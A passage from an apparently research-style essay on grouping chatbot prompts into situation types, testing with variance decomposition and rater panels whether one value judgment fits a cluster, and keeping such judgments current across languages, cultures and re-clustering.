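The gap between English and Georgian is only 2.7 points, which suggests that Clio recovers topics about equally well in all these languages. But the test could not show whether Clio loses cultural differences, because the prompts in every language came from the same set of topics. A Georgian prompt about health was meant to be the same kind of prompt as an English one, so Clio could have dropped every reference to local customs and still scored as well.

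An invented prompt in Arabic reads, "My father wants to fast for Ramadan, so he won't take his morning pills. As the eldest son, I have to decide. Should I crush them into his food before dawn?" Clio's summary, which can't include proper nouns, might be "Get advice on giving medication to a parent who is fasting", or just "Get advice on mixing a parent's medication into food", which also describes P1. A panel reading either summary wouldn't know that the fast is religious, that Islam exempts people who are ill, or that the son believes the decision is his. A summary could also omit expectations about whether a doctor should speak first to the patient or to the family.

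Embedding the original texts might not preserve these differences. *Knowing Is Not Telling (2026)* compared models' answers to matched prompts in Chinese and English, and notes that texts on similar topics can still interpret the same facts differently. The researchers therefore used embeddings only to supplement a written scheme for coding how each answer framed the facts.

A developer could add a second question to the summariser: "Does the user mention what their family, community or religion expects of them? If so, describe it." The answer could be "religious fast" or "eldest child expected to decide", without naming a person or place. But this captures only what users write, and people often leave out expectations that seem obvious to them.

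### Language and culture

The language of a prompt is an unreliable substitute for the missing information. People in Madrid, Mexico City and Los Angeles may all send P8 word for word while living with different laws, health systems and family expectations. Many people also write to assistants in English as a second language, so P1 could come from someone whose relatives never speak English at home. Separate situation types for English and Spanish would put that person in the wrong group and treat all Spanish speakers alike.

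A user's country is a better guide to law, but it still doesn't reliably predict which answer the user would want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture (2025)* describes a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Across 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, participants chose between answers that reflected different values. Preferences varied substantially within all five countries.

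In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from 14 language and region backgrounds read summaries of five stories in their own language and chose between pairs of morals, making over 2,100 choices. Their background influenced their choices, but less than whether the moral suited the story. This weakly supports using one judgment across cultures where the situation is the same. The support is weak because a moral written for another story is easy to reject. There were also only about 30 choices on average for each combination of story and background, too few to measure small differences.

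### A procedure for multilingual collections

A developer can check for both kinds of mistake in four steps.

**1. A developer can measure how well clusters predict language.** The homogeneity formula works with language as the label, but a lower score is now better. Suppose a collection is half English and half Spanish, and is split into two equal clusters. If one cluster is 90% English and the other is 90% Spanish, homogeneity is 0.53. If they are 60% English and 60% Spanish, it is 0.03. Small clusters raise the score by chance, so the developer should compare it with the score after shuffling the language labels.

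**2. Run translated pairs through the whole pipeline.** A few hundred prompts are enough to start with, provided that a fluent speaker checks the translations. The developer counts how often both versions land in the same cluster, then does the same for pairs of English paraphrases. If 90% of paraphrases stay together but only 65% of translations do, language is probably causing most of the difference. Combining this result with the first step helps to explain it:

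| Clusters predict language | Translations stay together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Speakers ask about different things |
| Yes | No | The pipeline groups by language |
| No | Yes | Language has little effect |
| No | No | The clusters are unstable in general |

**3. People from several populations should judge the same prompts.** For P8, these could include people in Spain, people in Mexico and Spanish speakers in the United States. *Whose Norms? (2026)* asked 200 people in five countries what they would personally choose in a scenario and, separately, what was socially expected. This design is useful because someone may know that a son is expected to manage his father's treatment and still want the assistant to question it.

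Language models are a poor substitute for these participants. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* had six models answer moral questionnaires as people from different countries. On average, the models' answers differed from those of real respondents more than twice as much for Japan (2.97) as for South Africa (1.24). Simulated panels would therefore misrepresent some populations much more than others.

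**4. A cluster should be split only where the judgments differ.** The difference should be larger than chance would explain and should change what the assistant does. With 40 people per country and opinion evenly divided, two countries would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing every pair of five countries on 100 clusters takes 1,000 tests, so about 50 would show a significant difference even if the populations all agreed. Retesting the apparent differences with new participants would remove most of these false positives.

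Before splitting the cluster, the developer should ask why the populations disagree. Perhaps one panel assumed that the father in P1 had long ago asked his children to manage his medicines. The developer can state that assumption in the prompt and ask both panels again. If they agree, the developer should split the cluster by whether the father gave permission and can ignore nationality.

### The risk of fixing stereotypes in place

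Even a careful split by population could lead an assistant to apply a group's average to every individual in it. An assistant that assumes a Mexican user's family makes decisions together might fail a user who is trying to get away from that expectation. The assumption could also remain in use after attitudes have changed, especially if nobody repeats the survey.

The numbers often support this objection. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another want the assistant to raise the father's refusal first, and the two countries have equal numbers of users. A single rule gives 50% of users an answer they don't want. A separate rule for each country lowers this only to 40%, and it treats people differently because of where they live. In such cases the developer should keep the cluster together and have the assistant ask who usually makes these decisions in the family. A split by country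 is easier to defend when the difference is large or comes from the law, but even then what a user says should override it.

Leaving every cluster whole isn't neutral either, because the shared judgment then reflects whoever was on the panel. *CoVal* averaged less than one participant per country on each prompt, too few to tell whether countries disagree about a particular prompt. The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation included only Americans, so it isn't evidence that parents in India or Nigeria would also consider igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline.

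## Testing whether one value judgment fits a whole cluster

Testing whether a cluster is a situation type requires people's value judgments on several of its prompts, whereas computing the silhouette score, V-measure or stability does not. The test needs far fewer judgments than judging every prompt in the collection would, and the same judgments can be used to test any number of partitions.

### Three sources of variation

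Suppose raters read one prompt at a time and score how strongly the assistant should raise a concern before helping, from 0 (just help) to 10 (give no help until the user has discussed the concern). They don't see the cluster's name or its other prompts, because seeing those might tempt them to give matching scores.

Their ratings will vary because clusters differ, because prompts within a cluster differ, and because people disagree about the same prompt. Let *y* be one person's rating, *μₚ* the average rating that everyone would give prompt *p*, and *μ_c* the average of *μₚ* across a cluster. The total variance is then

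$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_c)}_{B}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_p-\mu_c)^2\big]}_{W}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu_p)^2\big]}_{R}$$

Only *W*, the variation between prompts in the same cluster, counts against the partition. *B* measures differences between clusters, which a good partition should have. *R* measures disagreement between people who read the same prompt, and it wouldn't change even if every prompt had its own cluster.

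For a given set of prompts, *B* and *W* add up to a fixed amount, *V*. A better partition has more of *V* between clusters and less within them. The share between clusters is 1 − *W*/*V*, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 if all the prompts in each cluster call for the same average judgment.

The approach comes from generalisability theory, a branch of test theory that models each source of error separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that researchers who used the theory to assess people's performance found that scores depended heavily on which tasks each person got. A value judgment about a cluster can depend just as heavily on which prompts the raters saw.

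Each rater should see prompts from many clusters, in random order. If each cluster had its own panel of raters, a strict panel would make its cluster look different from the others and inflate *B*. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that giving separate batches of items to separate sets of raters increased the overall variance.

### Correcting for rater noise

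Nobody can observe *μₚ* directly. A developer has only the average of *n* ratings, *ȳₚ*, and chance differences between raters add *R*/*n* to its variance. For *N* prompts in *K* clusters, the estimates are

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_p\sum_r (y_{pr}-\bar y_p)^2}{N(n-1)},\qquad \hat W=\frac{\sum_p(\bar y_p-\bar y_{c(p)})^2}{N-K}-\frac{\hat R}{n}$$

Here *ȳ_c(p)* is the average for the cluster that contains *p*. Treating all the prompts as one cluster gives the estimate of *V*.

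Suppose eight people rate each prompt, *R* is 8, and the average ratings are 7 for P1 (a father refuses his pills), 6 for P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic) and 2 for P7 (a doctor has told the family to crush the pills). The noise is 8/8, or 1. Subtracting this lowers the variance from 12.5 to 11.5 for a cluster of P1 and P7, and from 0.5 to −0.5 for a cluster of P1 and P2. The negative estimate means the two averages differ by less than rater noise would typically produce, so there is no sign that P1 and P2 need different judgments.

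*V* can also be zero or negative. *Poolwise* (2026) estimated how much of the variance in human ratings of chatbot answers lay between prompts. The share was 0.26 in the HelpSteer collection but −0.01 in its successor, HelpSteer2. When *V* is zero or negative, the raters' question doesn't distinguish between prompts, so no partition can pass or fail.

The correction requires at least two ratings per prompt. This rules out most votes from Chatbot Arena, where over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). Beyond that minimum, the evidence is mixed on whether to spend a rating budget on more prompts or on more ratings per prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings from rating many documents once than from rating half as many twice. *How Many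 Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes that the best balance depends on the measure, and that as many as 100 raters per item can be worthwhile.

For this test, 200 prompts with five raters each is a reasonable minimum. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculated that a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting differences between dialogues when those differences account for only 6% of the variance. Telling two similar partitions apart would require a larger study.

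### An example with 200 prompts

For example, 200 prompts might divide evenly into 20 topics and also into 20 decisions, with ten prompts in every group. Eight people rate each prompt, for 1,600 ratings. *R* is 8, so the noise is 8/8 = 1. The variance of the 200 averages is 5, so *V* is 5 − 1 = 4.

| Partition | Variance within clusters | *W* after correction | Share of *V* captured |
|---|---|---|---|
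| Random groups of ten | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| By topic | 4.0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| By decision | 2.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% |

If the developer shuffled the prompts into random groups thousands of times, about 95% of the shuffles would give a *W* between 3.7 and 4.3 by chance. The topic partition is clearly better than that, so topic carries some information about the right judgment. The decision partition captures much more of that information, but a typical prompt in it still differs from its cluster's average by about 1.2 points.

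Skipping the correction would understate how much of the variation each partition captures. With only two raters per prompt, the noise would be 4 and the uncorrected variances about 8, 7 and 5.5. The topic partition would then seem to capture 12.5% of the variation, and the decision partition 31%.

The number of clusters also affects how well they appear to fit. A common measure of fit, η², is the share of the variance in the prompts' averages that lies between groups, and it isn't corrected for chance. Dividing *N* prompts at random into *K* groups gives an expected η² of (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which for these prompts is 10% with 20 groups but 50% with 100. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) divided 1,600 rated news summaries into 100 groups, for which the η² expected by chance was 0.062. A developer who uses η² should therefore compare each partition with random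 groups of the same sizes.

### Predicting held-out prompts

*W* doesn't penalise needless splitting. If the developer randomly cut every decision cluster in half, *W* would stay at about 1.5, but the developer would have half as many judgments to rely on for each cluster.

A transfer test measures this cost. The developer hides the ratings of one prompt, predicts them from the average of the cluster's other members, and repeats this for every prompt. With *m* prompts per cluster, and after subtracting the noise in the hidden prompt's own ratings, the expected squared error is

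$$T=W+\frac{W+R/n}{m-1}$$

The fraction is the cost of having few other members to learn from.

| Partition | Clusters | *W* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| By topic | 20 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| By decision | 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| By decision, then cut at random into fives | 40 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| By decision, then cut at random into pairs | 100 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Predictions from pairs are no better than the average of all 200 prompts. Splitting the decision clusters into groups of five would be worthwhile only if it brought *W* below about 1.2.

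*T* is easier to interpret as a number of people. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proposes a measure called rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined labels would score as well as a classifier. Asking *k* new people about the hidden prompt would give a squared error of *R*/*k*. The decision partition therefore predicts a new prompt's average rating about as well as asking four or five people would, while using the overall average as the prediction does about as well as asking two.

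The developer should first remove near-copies, because they make the test too easy. For example, predicting P8 from P1 shows only that the pipeline can recognise a translation. If the developer has used some of the judgments to write or revise the category definitions, they should also test on new prompts.

In a stricter version of the test, the developer would predict ratings across topics. Within the cluster about overriding someone's wishes, they would use only medicine prompts such as P1 to predict the ratings of money prompts such as P2. If the error is about as low as when the predictions also draw on other money prompts, the judgment carries over between topics. The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation gave weak evidence of such transfer, but its software had preselected values that resembled each participant's own.

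### How much people disagree

Datasets with many judgments per dilemma show how large *R* can be. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma. Each verdict is a judgment of whether the original poster's behaviour was acceptable, with a reason.

The dilemmas fall almost equally into five bands, from 50–60% agreement on the majority verdict up to 90–100%. This even spread may reflect how the researchers chose the dilemmas, so it doesn't show how often people on the forum disagree, but it does allow a rough estimate of *R* for this set. If we use the midpoint of each band, the average variance between verdicts on the same dilemma is about 0.17. The total variance of yes/no verdicts is at most 0.25, so at least two thirds of the variation is between people judging the same dilemma. Even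 a perfect partition could explain no more than the remaining third. Commenters can read one another's verdicts, so independent raters might disagree more.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The study deliberately included many borderline prompts. Measured features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits.

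Those traits miss much of what makes people differ. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's own ratings, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by an average of 20 points. With ratings averaged over everyone, they were off by 25. So a single judgment for a cluster will be far from what many individuals want, however well the prompts are clustered.

Such differences can also be stable. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studied how people appraise emotional situations and found that participants' deviations from the others on half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their deviations on the other half. A larger panel would measure such differences more accurately but wouldn't remove them.

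Whether judgments vary more between prompts or between raters depends on the question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, fitted a logistic model to their survey on breaking moral rules. The variance between dilemmas was about five times the variance in participants' general readiness to break rules. Dilemmas account for about 30% of the total variance when the total includes the variance that a logistic model assumes for each individual choice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where people chose between two stories, differences between annotators exceeded differences between story pairs in 12 of 18 comparisons.

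A small pilot is the best way to decide how many raters to use. The reliability of an average of *n* ratings is *V*/(*V* + *R*/*n*). In the invented example, this is 0.8 with eight raters and would reach 0.9 with 18. Some questions need many more raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how well emojis fit sentences, estimated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators.

### What raters should judge

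Raters should judge what the assistant does, because judging the prompt alone can mislead. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels that marked prompts as malicious with people's verdicts on whether the whole exchange was harmful. Two people agreed with each other on 93% of exchanges, but the prompt labels matched their verdicts only 57% and 61% of the time, mostly because models had answered malicious prompts safely. A cluster of prompts that all sound dangerous may include some that the assistant should refuse and others that it should carefully help with.

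Raters also have to answer the same question about every prompt. The answers that participants ranked in *CoVal* differed from one prompt to the next, so the rankings can't show whether two prompts need the same treatment. A developer could instead write four answers to every prompt using the same strategies:

- help at once
- ask a question first
- raise a concern and then help
- decline

A ranking of four strategies contains six yes/no comparisons, such as whether asking a question is better than declining. The developer can calculate *W* for each comparison and add the results. The same method works if raters rank a fixed list of values.

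Verdicts and rankings don't record raters' reasons. Raters might give an average of 7 to both P1 and P3, in which a user has stopped taking antidepressants and asks whether to tell a spouse. They would be concerned about the father's refusal in P1 and about the danger of stopping the drug suddenly in P3. A cluster of these two prompts would have a *W* of zero, but guidance to ask why the father refuses would be useless for P3. If raters add a sentence explaining each verdict, a model can sort the explanations into a fixed list of reasons, and the developer can test each reason as a separate yes/no judgment.

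Such a list can be fairly short. Russo and colleagues reduced 3,783 expressions of value to 60 categories, and five people checked the result. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used 21 categories of preference, and people chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. Those categories were useful in every topic, which is mild evidence that people's reasons apply across subjects.

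Comparing reasons takes more raters than comparing verdicts, because people's reasons vary widely. In Russo and colleagues' data, even the most common value, autonomy, made up only 5.5% of all mentions. A practical compromise is to collect ratings from everyone and use the written reasons mainly to check clusters that seem to pass.

### Rare exceptions

A low *W* can hide a serious mistake. Suppose 98 of the 100 prompts in a cluster have a true average of 2, and the other two have a true average of 9. *W* is 0.96, lower than for the decision partition in the invented example, but the assistant would help at once in two cases where people wanted it to hold back.

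A developer should therefore report the prompts furthest from their cluster's judgment as well as the average. The direction of the gap matters too, because needless caution about compound interest (P6) does less harm than careless help with hidden medication. With eight raters and an *R* of 8, rater noise alone will put about one prompt in 200 at least 2.8 points from its cluster's judgment, so new raters should judge the worst cases before anyone acts on them.

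Small random samples usually miss rare exceptions, so the developer should also test prompts for which the judgment seems likely to fail, such as those that a different clustering would separate from the rest or that a language model flags as risky. These prompts should be included in the report of worst cases but left out of the estimate of *W*, because they would exaggerate how often the judgment fails.

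### Language models as raters

Language models could rate thousands of prompts cheaply, but they can stand in for people only on questions where someone has measured how well the two agree, because agreement on one question is little evidence of agreement on another. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) had GPT-4o compare responses with particular values. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.75, almost as closely as people's ratings correlated with one another (0.76). In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between models' and people's ratings of chatbot behaviour ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference.

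Models match people's judgments least well on the dilemmas that divide people most. Russo and colleagues combined the verdicts of ten models and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts for each action with the share among people. The two shares differed by an average of 22 percentage points, and by about 30 points for the most divisive dilemmas. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Asking a model eight times is therefore a poor substitute for asking eight people, and would badly underestimate *R*.

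Models' ratings can also vary between prompts when people's ratings don't. *Poolwise* found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variance in the scores that six models trained to score answers gave on HelpSteer2, compared with an estimated share of about zero for human ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, a model's ratings of factual consistency varied significantly from one news article to another, while the experts' ratings varied no more than chance would explain.

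The developer should check whether the model's ratings and people's judgments agree on which prompts differ from the rest of their cluster, because a high overall correlation isn't enough to show this. In the invented example, if a model gave every prompt the correct average for its decision cluster, its ratings would correlate at 0.79 with people's true average judgments. But those ratings would give a *W* of zero, because they would be identical within each cluster.

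### Studies that come close

There seems to be no published study that runs this test on clusters of chatbot prompts. Several have some of the necessary parts:

- *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) combines human feedback with topic clusters, though HDBSCAN left 32% of the prompts unassigned. It does not divide the variation in judgments between and within those clusters.
- *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sorted Chatbot Arena prompts into 20 and 50 topics with k-means and analysed the votes in each. The votes compare models, and the study acknowledges that prompts still differ within topics.
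- Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria people wrote for *CoVal* could predict choices between new answers. They predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time, both for the original participants and for new ones, and matched about 75% of the crowd's ordering. This is transfer to new answers and new people, but each criterion stayed with its own prompt.

*PluriHarms* would probably give a first result fastest. It has 100 ratings per prompt on a single scale, so rater noise would be very small, and the only preparation needed would be grouping the 150 prompts by topic and by decision. The result would apply to judgments of harm on mostly borderline prompts, not to everyday requests.

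*CoVal* is larger, but someone would first have to label each answer by its strategy. Its prompts are also synthetic, written to cover 12 principles from OpenAI's Model Spec. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that grouping by decision works better than grouping by topic remains a hypothesis, and the invented figures above don't support it.

### When to split, merge or wait

The developer should set a tolerance before looking at the results. The tolerance is the smallest difference in judgment that would change what the assistant does, and the rules below assume it is 2 points.

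| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Some prompts differ from the rest by more than 2 points, and new raters confirm it | Split, if a written condition separates them |
| Two clusters differ by clearly less than 2 points, for the same reasons | Merge |
| The difference could be either side of 2 points | Leave undecided and collect more judgments |
| Prompts have similar averages, but people disagree about each one | Keep the cluster, since regrouping won't help |
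| The cluster's judgment could cause serious harm for a few prompts | Separate them, even if *T* gets no better |

If the developer splits a cluster on a condition, the assistant must be able to find out whether that condition holds. A long enough search will find a condition that divides the rated prompts neatly by chance, so the developer should check that the split also lowers *T* on prompts that weren't used to find it.

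Failing to find a significant difference between two clusters isn't a reason to merge them, because a small study may miss a large difference. With ten prompts per cluster, eight raters per prompt and the decision partition's *W* of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.4 points. The whole interval stays within the tolerance only if the observed difference is below 0.6. Doubling the number of prompts narrows the interval to ±1.0, while doubling the raters narrows it only to ±1.2, so the money is better spent on new prompts.

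Some clusters will remain undecided because they are too rare to supply enough prompts, or because cases shade into one another, as they do between P1 and P7. The developer should record these clusters as undecided instead of giving them the judgment of their nearest neighbour. Otherwise, later readers of the list of situation types will assume that people have judged these clusters.

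## Applying judgments to new prompts and keeping the groups current

Once people have judged a situation type, the assistant has to recognise new prompts that belong to it. It also has to recognise prompts that belong to no judged type, or it will apply judgments that people made for other situations. Both tasks get harder over time because people find new uses for assistants and developers regroup the prompts.

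### Assigning a new prompt to a group

Suppose a panel has judged only P1 (a father refuses his pills) and decided that the assistant should ask about the refusal before explaining how to crush the pills. A user then sends P7 (a doctor has told the family to crush the pills).

The method that takes the least compute is to embed P7 and apply the judgment of the cluster with the nearest centre. In the two-dimensional example, P7's squared distance from the medicine centre is 1.04, while P1's is 1.64. The assistant therefore asks the carer about a refusal that isn't in the prompt. Rejecting prompts that are far from every centre wouldn't help, because P7 is closer to the medicine centre than P1, the prompt the panel judged.

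A model that reads category definitions can do better if the definitions are precise. For example, P7 fits "giving medicine to a relative" but not "acting against another adult's refusal". If the model has to pick a category from the list, though, it may still choose the refusal category as the closest.

A confidence threshold is meant to catch such cases. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe the usual rule. The model gives each of *K* options a probability *pₖ*, and the software accepts the most likely option only if

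$$\max_k p_k \ge \tau$$

Otherwise it passes the decision to a stronger model or a person. But the probabilities add up to 1 across the listed options. If the only options are acting against a refusal and disclosing a secret, a model might give P7 a 95% probability of being about a refusal just because it is clearly not about a secret. Adding a "none of these" option lets the model assign that probability elsewhere.

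| Method | Likely result for P7 |
|---|---|
| Nearest centre | Receives P1's judgment |
| Broad definition | Receives P1's judgment |
| Precise definition, forced choice | May receive P1's judgment |
| Precise definition with a threshold only | May receive P1's judgment, with high confidence |
| Precise definition with a threshold and "none of these" | Receives no judgment, and joins a list for review |

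In the last case the assistant falls back on its general training, which will often be good enough for a request like P7.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested the "none of these" answer with 150 kinds of request and 1,000 test requests that fitted none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw only the list of labels, recognised 85.6% of those 1,000, while a smaller model trained on labelled examples recognised 58.1%. P7 would be harder than most of these requests if the list included a category for P1. Claude also adapted at once to a new list. When they split the 150 kinds in half, a classifier trained on one half scored 0% on the other, while Claude scored 94% on both. A developer who uses written definitions can therefore add a situation type without retraining anything.

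The drawback is cost. Claude took about a second per request and cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. At that price, sorting the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in July 2025 would cost $650,000 a day, and long conversations would cost more. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a cheaper arrangement. A small classifier sorts the requests it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model, which picks from the classifier's top candidates or answers "out of scope". This is sensible for most traffic, but if the classifier puts P7 in the same group as P1 with high confidence, P7 will never reach the language model. For categories where a mistake could do serious harm, the language model should check every prompt.

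Long lists of categories also cause problems. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that shortening the list made every language model tested better at spotting requests that fit no category. A developer with hundreds of situation types could have the model choose a broad category first and then a narrow one. If the broad categories are topics, a type such as overriding a relative's wishes has to appear under each topic where it arises.

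### Matching a conversation to the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues built a prototype on GPT-4 that looks up a judgment at every turn of the conversation. It matches the conversation's current context phrases to those on the edges of the moral graph and retrieves the value with the highest PageRank score for that context. The model then works out which items on that values card apply and writes a reply that attends to them.

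The user in P1 might answer the assistant's first question by explaining that the father has dementia and that his doctor suggested hiding the pills. This would change the context from a relative's refusal to an agreed treatment, and a different value could apply. A system that assigned the conversation to a group only once, after the first message, would keep using the old judgment.

Matching phrases still leaves the problem of P7. If the graph has edges only for contexts like P1's, the closest phrase may still be about refusal, so this step needs a "none of these" answer too. The ranking can also have gaps. Klingefjord and colleagues left out value conflicts that participants couldn't resolve, which happened about 4% of the time, and the model has to use its own discretion in those cases.

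A developer could instead use the graph in training. People or a model would rate possible replies by how well they follow the retrieved value, and the assistant would learn from the ratings. This avoids a lookup at every turn, but makes it harder to tell which value shaped an answer. The evidence for the lookup is limited, since Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate it with one conversation between an author and the prototype. Nobody has measured how often it finds the right context.

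### Retrieving judged cases

A developer can also skip the groups and have the assistant reason from the prompts people have judged that are most similar to the new one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this to the way lawyers use precedent and argues that people can often agree on particular cases when they can't agree on principles.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a version with three steps. Software retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or not applicable. Finally, the decisions in those precedents determine the new decision.

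Chen and Zhang compared using precedents with applying written guidelines in five groups. Three were Reddit communities deciding whether to remove comments, and two were sets of people rating how toxic posts were. They measured accuracy as agreement with the group's own past decisions or ratings. In four of the five groups, precedents raised people's accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points and a language model's by 21 to 33. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where neither gain was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

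In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, people who read the retrieved cases but made the final decision freely did no better than with guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions from guidelines, so a developer should test both binding and non-binding precedents.

Retrieval can draw on prompts from more than one cluster. In the two-dimensional example, k-means put the prompt about a mother's savings and an unproven cancer cure in the medicine cluster. The prompt's four nearest neighbours are P2, P3, P4 and P7, two from each cluster, all at a squared distance of 6.25. A model that read all four could choose P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic) as the relevant precedent.

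But retrieval still depends on a measure of similarity. Chen and Zhang found that when few cases were retrieved, even a perfect selector sometimes failed because none of them had the right decision. For P7, a search would find P1 and its near-copies. The selection step could reject them all, which is better than applying the wrong judgment but leaves P7 without a judgment. For P1, a search by topic might never find P2. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise argues that a legal analogy requires a judgment about which facts are relevant, which counting similar facts can't supply. Searching on decision summaries instead of the original prompts should find more useful cases.

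*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents COMETH, a system that instead groups scenarios by how people's judgments of them are distributed. A new scenario has no judgments yet, so a language model extracts neutral yes/no features from it, and a statistical model uses these to predict how people would judge it. For hidden medication, the features might include whether the person has refused and whether a doctor has approved.

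### Building a collection of cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to fill the gaps between judged cases. They began with 33 legal questions and ran workshops with 20 legal experts, who named the facts that would change which kind of answer was appropriate. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, these included whether any players were children. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question by changing one such fact. In the last step, members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, including a refusal, a specific answer and a follow-up question.

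This would suit P1 well. If a nurse said that a doctor's approval mattered, the model would write something close to P7, and people would judge it separately before any user sent it. Klingefjord and colleagues object that case-based approaches require someone to choose the experts in advance. Feng and colleagues describe a process but don't report whether it improves an assistant's answers.

There is some evidence that training on example cases helps. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained small models to reason about safety from either detailed rules or brief rules with example cases. For Llama 3 8B, one kind of attack succeeded 38% of the time after training on detailed rules and 30% after training on cases. The models trained on cases were also more helpful with harmless requests. The researchers used the cases to illustrate kinds of harm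 and did not retrieve cases to match each new prompt.

### How retrieved cases can mislead

A newer study suggests caution about showing a model past cases and letting it decide. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. Each request came with a written policy and three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Three other models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not.

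Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 to 22 points. One mistaken judgment in a collection could therefore be repeated on many similar prompts.

The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, cases that clearly deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the borderline request, perhaps because it looked weak by comparison. An assistant that retrieved P7 might likewise become stricter with a user whose father has early dementia and hasn't yet seen a doctor.

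Retrieved cases with correct decisions even lowered Opus's agreement with human reviewers by 20 points and Sol's by 15. This is a serious warning, although the reviewers were applying a written policy that the models could also read. Value judgments often have no such policy, so the cases may be the only guidance. These results may also apply less to Chen and Zhang's procedure, because the language model considers one past case at a time and the selected precedents determine the outcome.

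For most developers, a mixture of written situation types and retrieval is probably best. The written types can cover common prompts, since a panel can read and approve a list of them in advance. Retrieval can handle prompts that fit no type or fall near a border between types.

### How groups go out of date

Dar warns that an old taxonomy can force "a stale lens" on new data. For example, an assistant might gain access to a pharmacy account, and a user might ask it to switch their father's tablets to a liquid that he won't notice in his tea. The nearest old category covers advice on hidden medication, but the assistant would now place the order itself, which the panel that judged that category never considered.

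A rising share of "none of these" answers warns that the groups may be out of date. In monthly samples of 1,000 prompts, an increase from 3% to 5% would be larger than chance usually produces. Assigning prompts to the nearest centre gives no such warning, because every prompt is placed in a group however poorly it fits.

Some changes inside a category leave that share unchanged. For example, if a care-home company adopts the assistant, a broad category that was mostly prompts like P1 could fill up with prompts like P7. To detect this, a developer can train a classifier to distinguish a category's judged prompts from its recent ones, much as Suh and Chang did for whole collections. If the classifier succeeds, someone should read the prompts it separates most easily.

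Re-clustering can separate a cluster from the judgments made about it. Cluster 17 in June may be unrelated to cluster 17 in March, and even a cluster that keeps its name may have lost the prompts that people judged. If a cluster splits and all its judged prompts go to one half, the other half has no judgment, even if it keeps the original name.

### Keeping judgments attached to their prompts

Dar's Taxi system keeps versions of the taxonomy separate from versions of the data. Nobody can edit a published taxonomy, only publish a new one, and old versions remain readable. New data can be sorted with an old taxonomy, and old data with a new one. A developer can extend this to value judgments:

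1. **Store each judgment with its prompt.** The record should include the exact text, any facts the raters received, the question they answered, their ratings and reasons, and the date. Using invented prompts avoids losing the link when a user deletes a conversation.
2. **Publish each grouping as a fixed version.** It should include the category definitions, the threshold, and the models and instructions that assign prompts.
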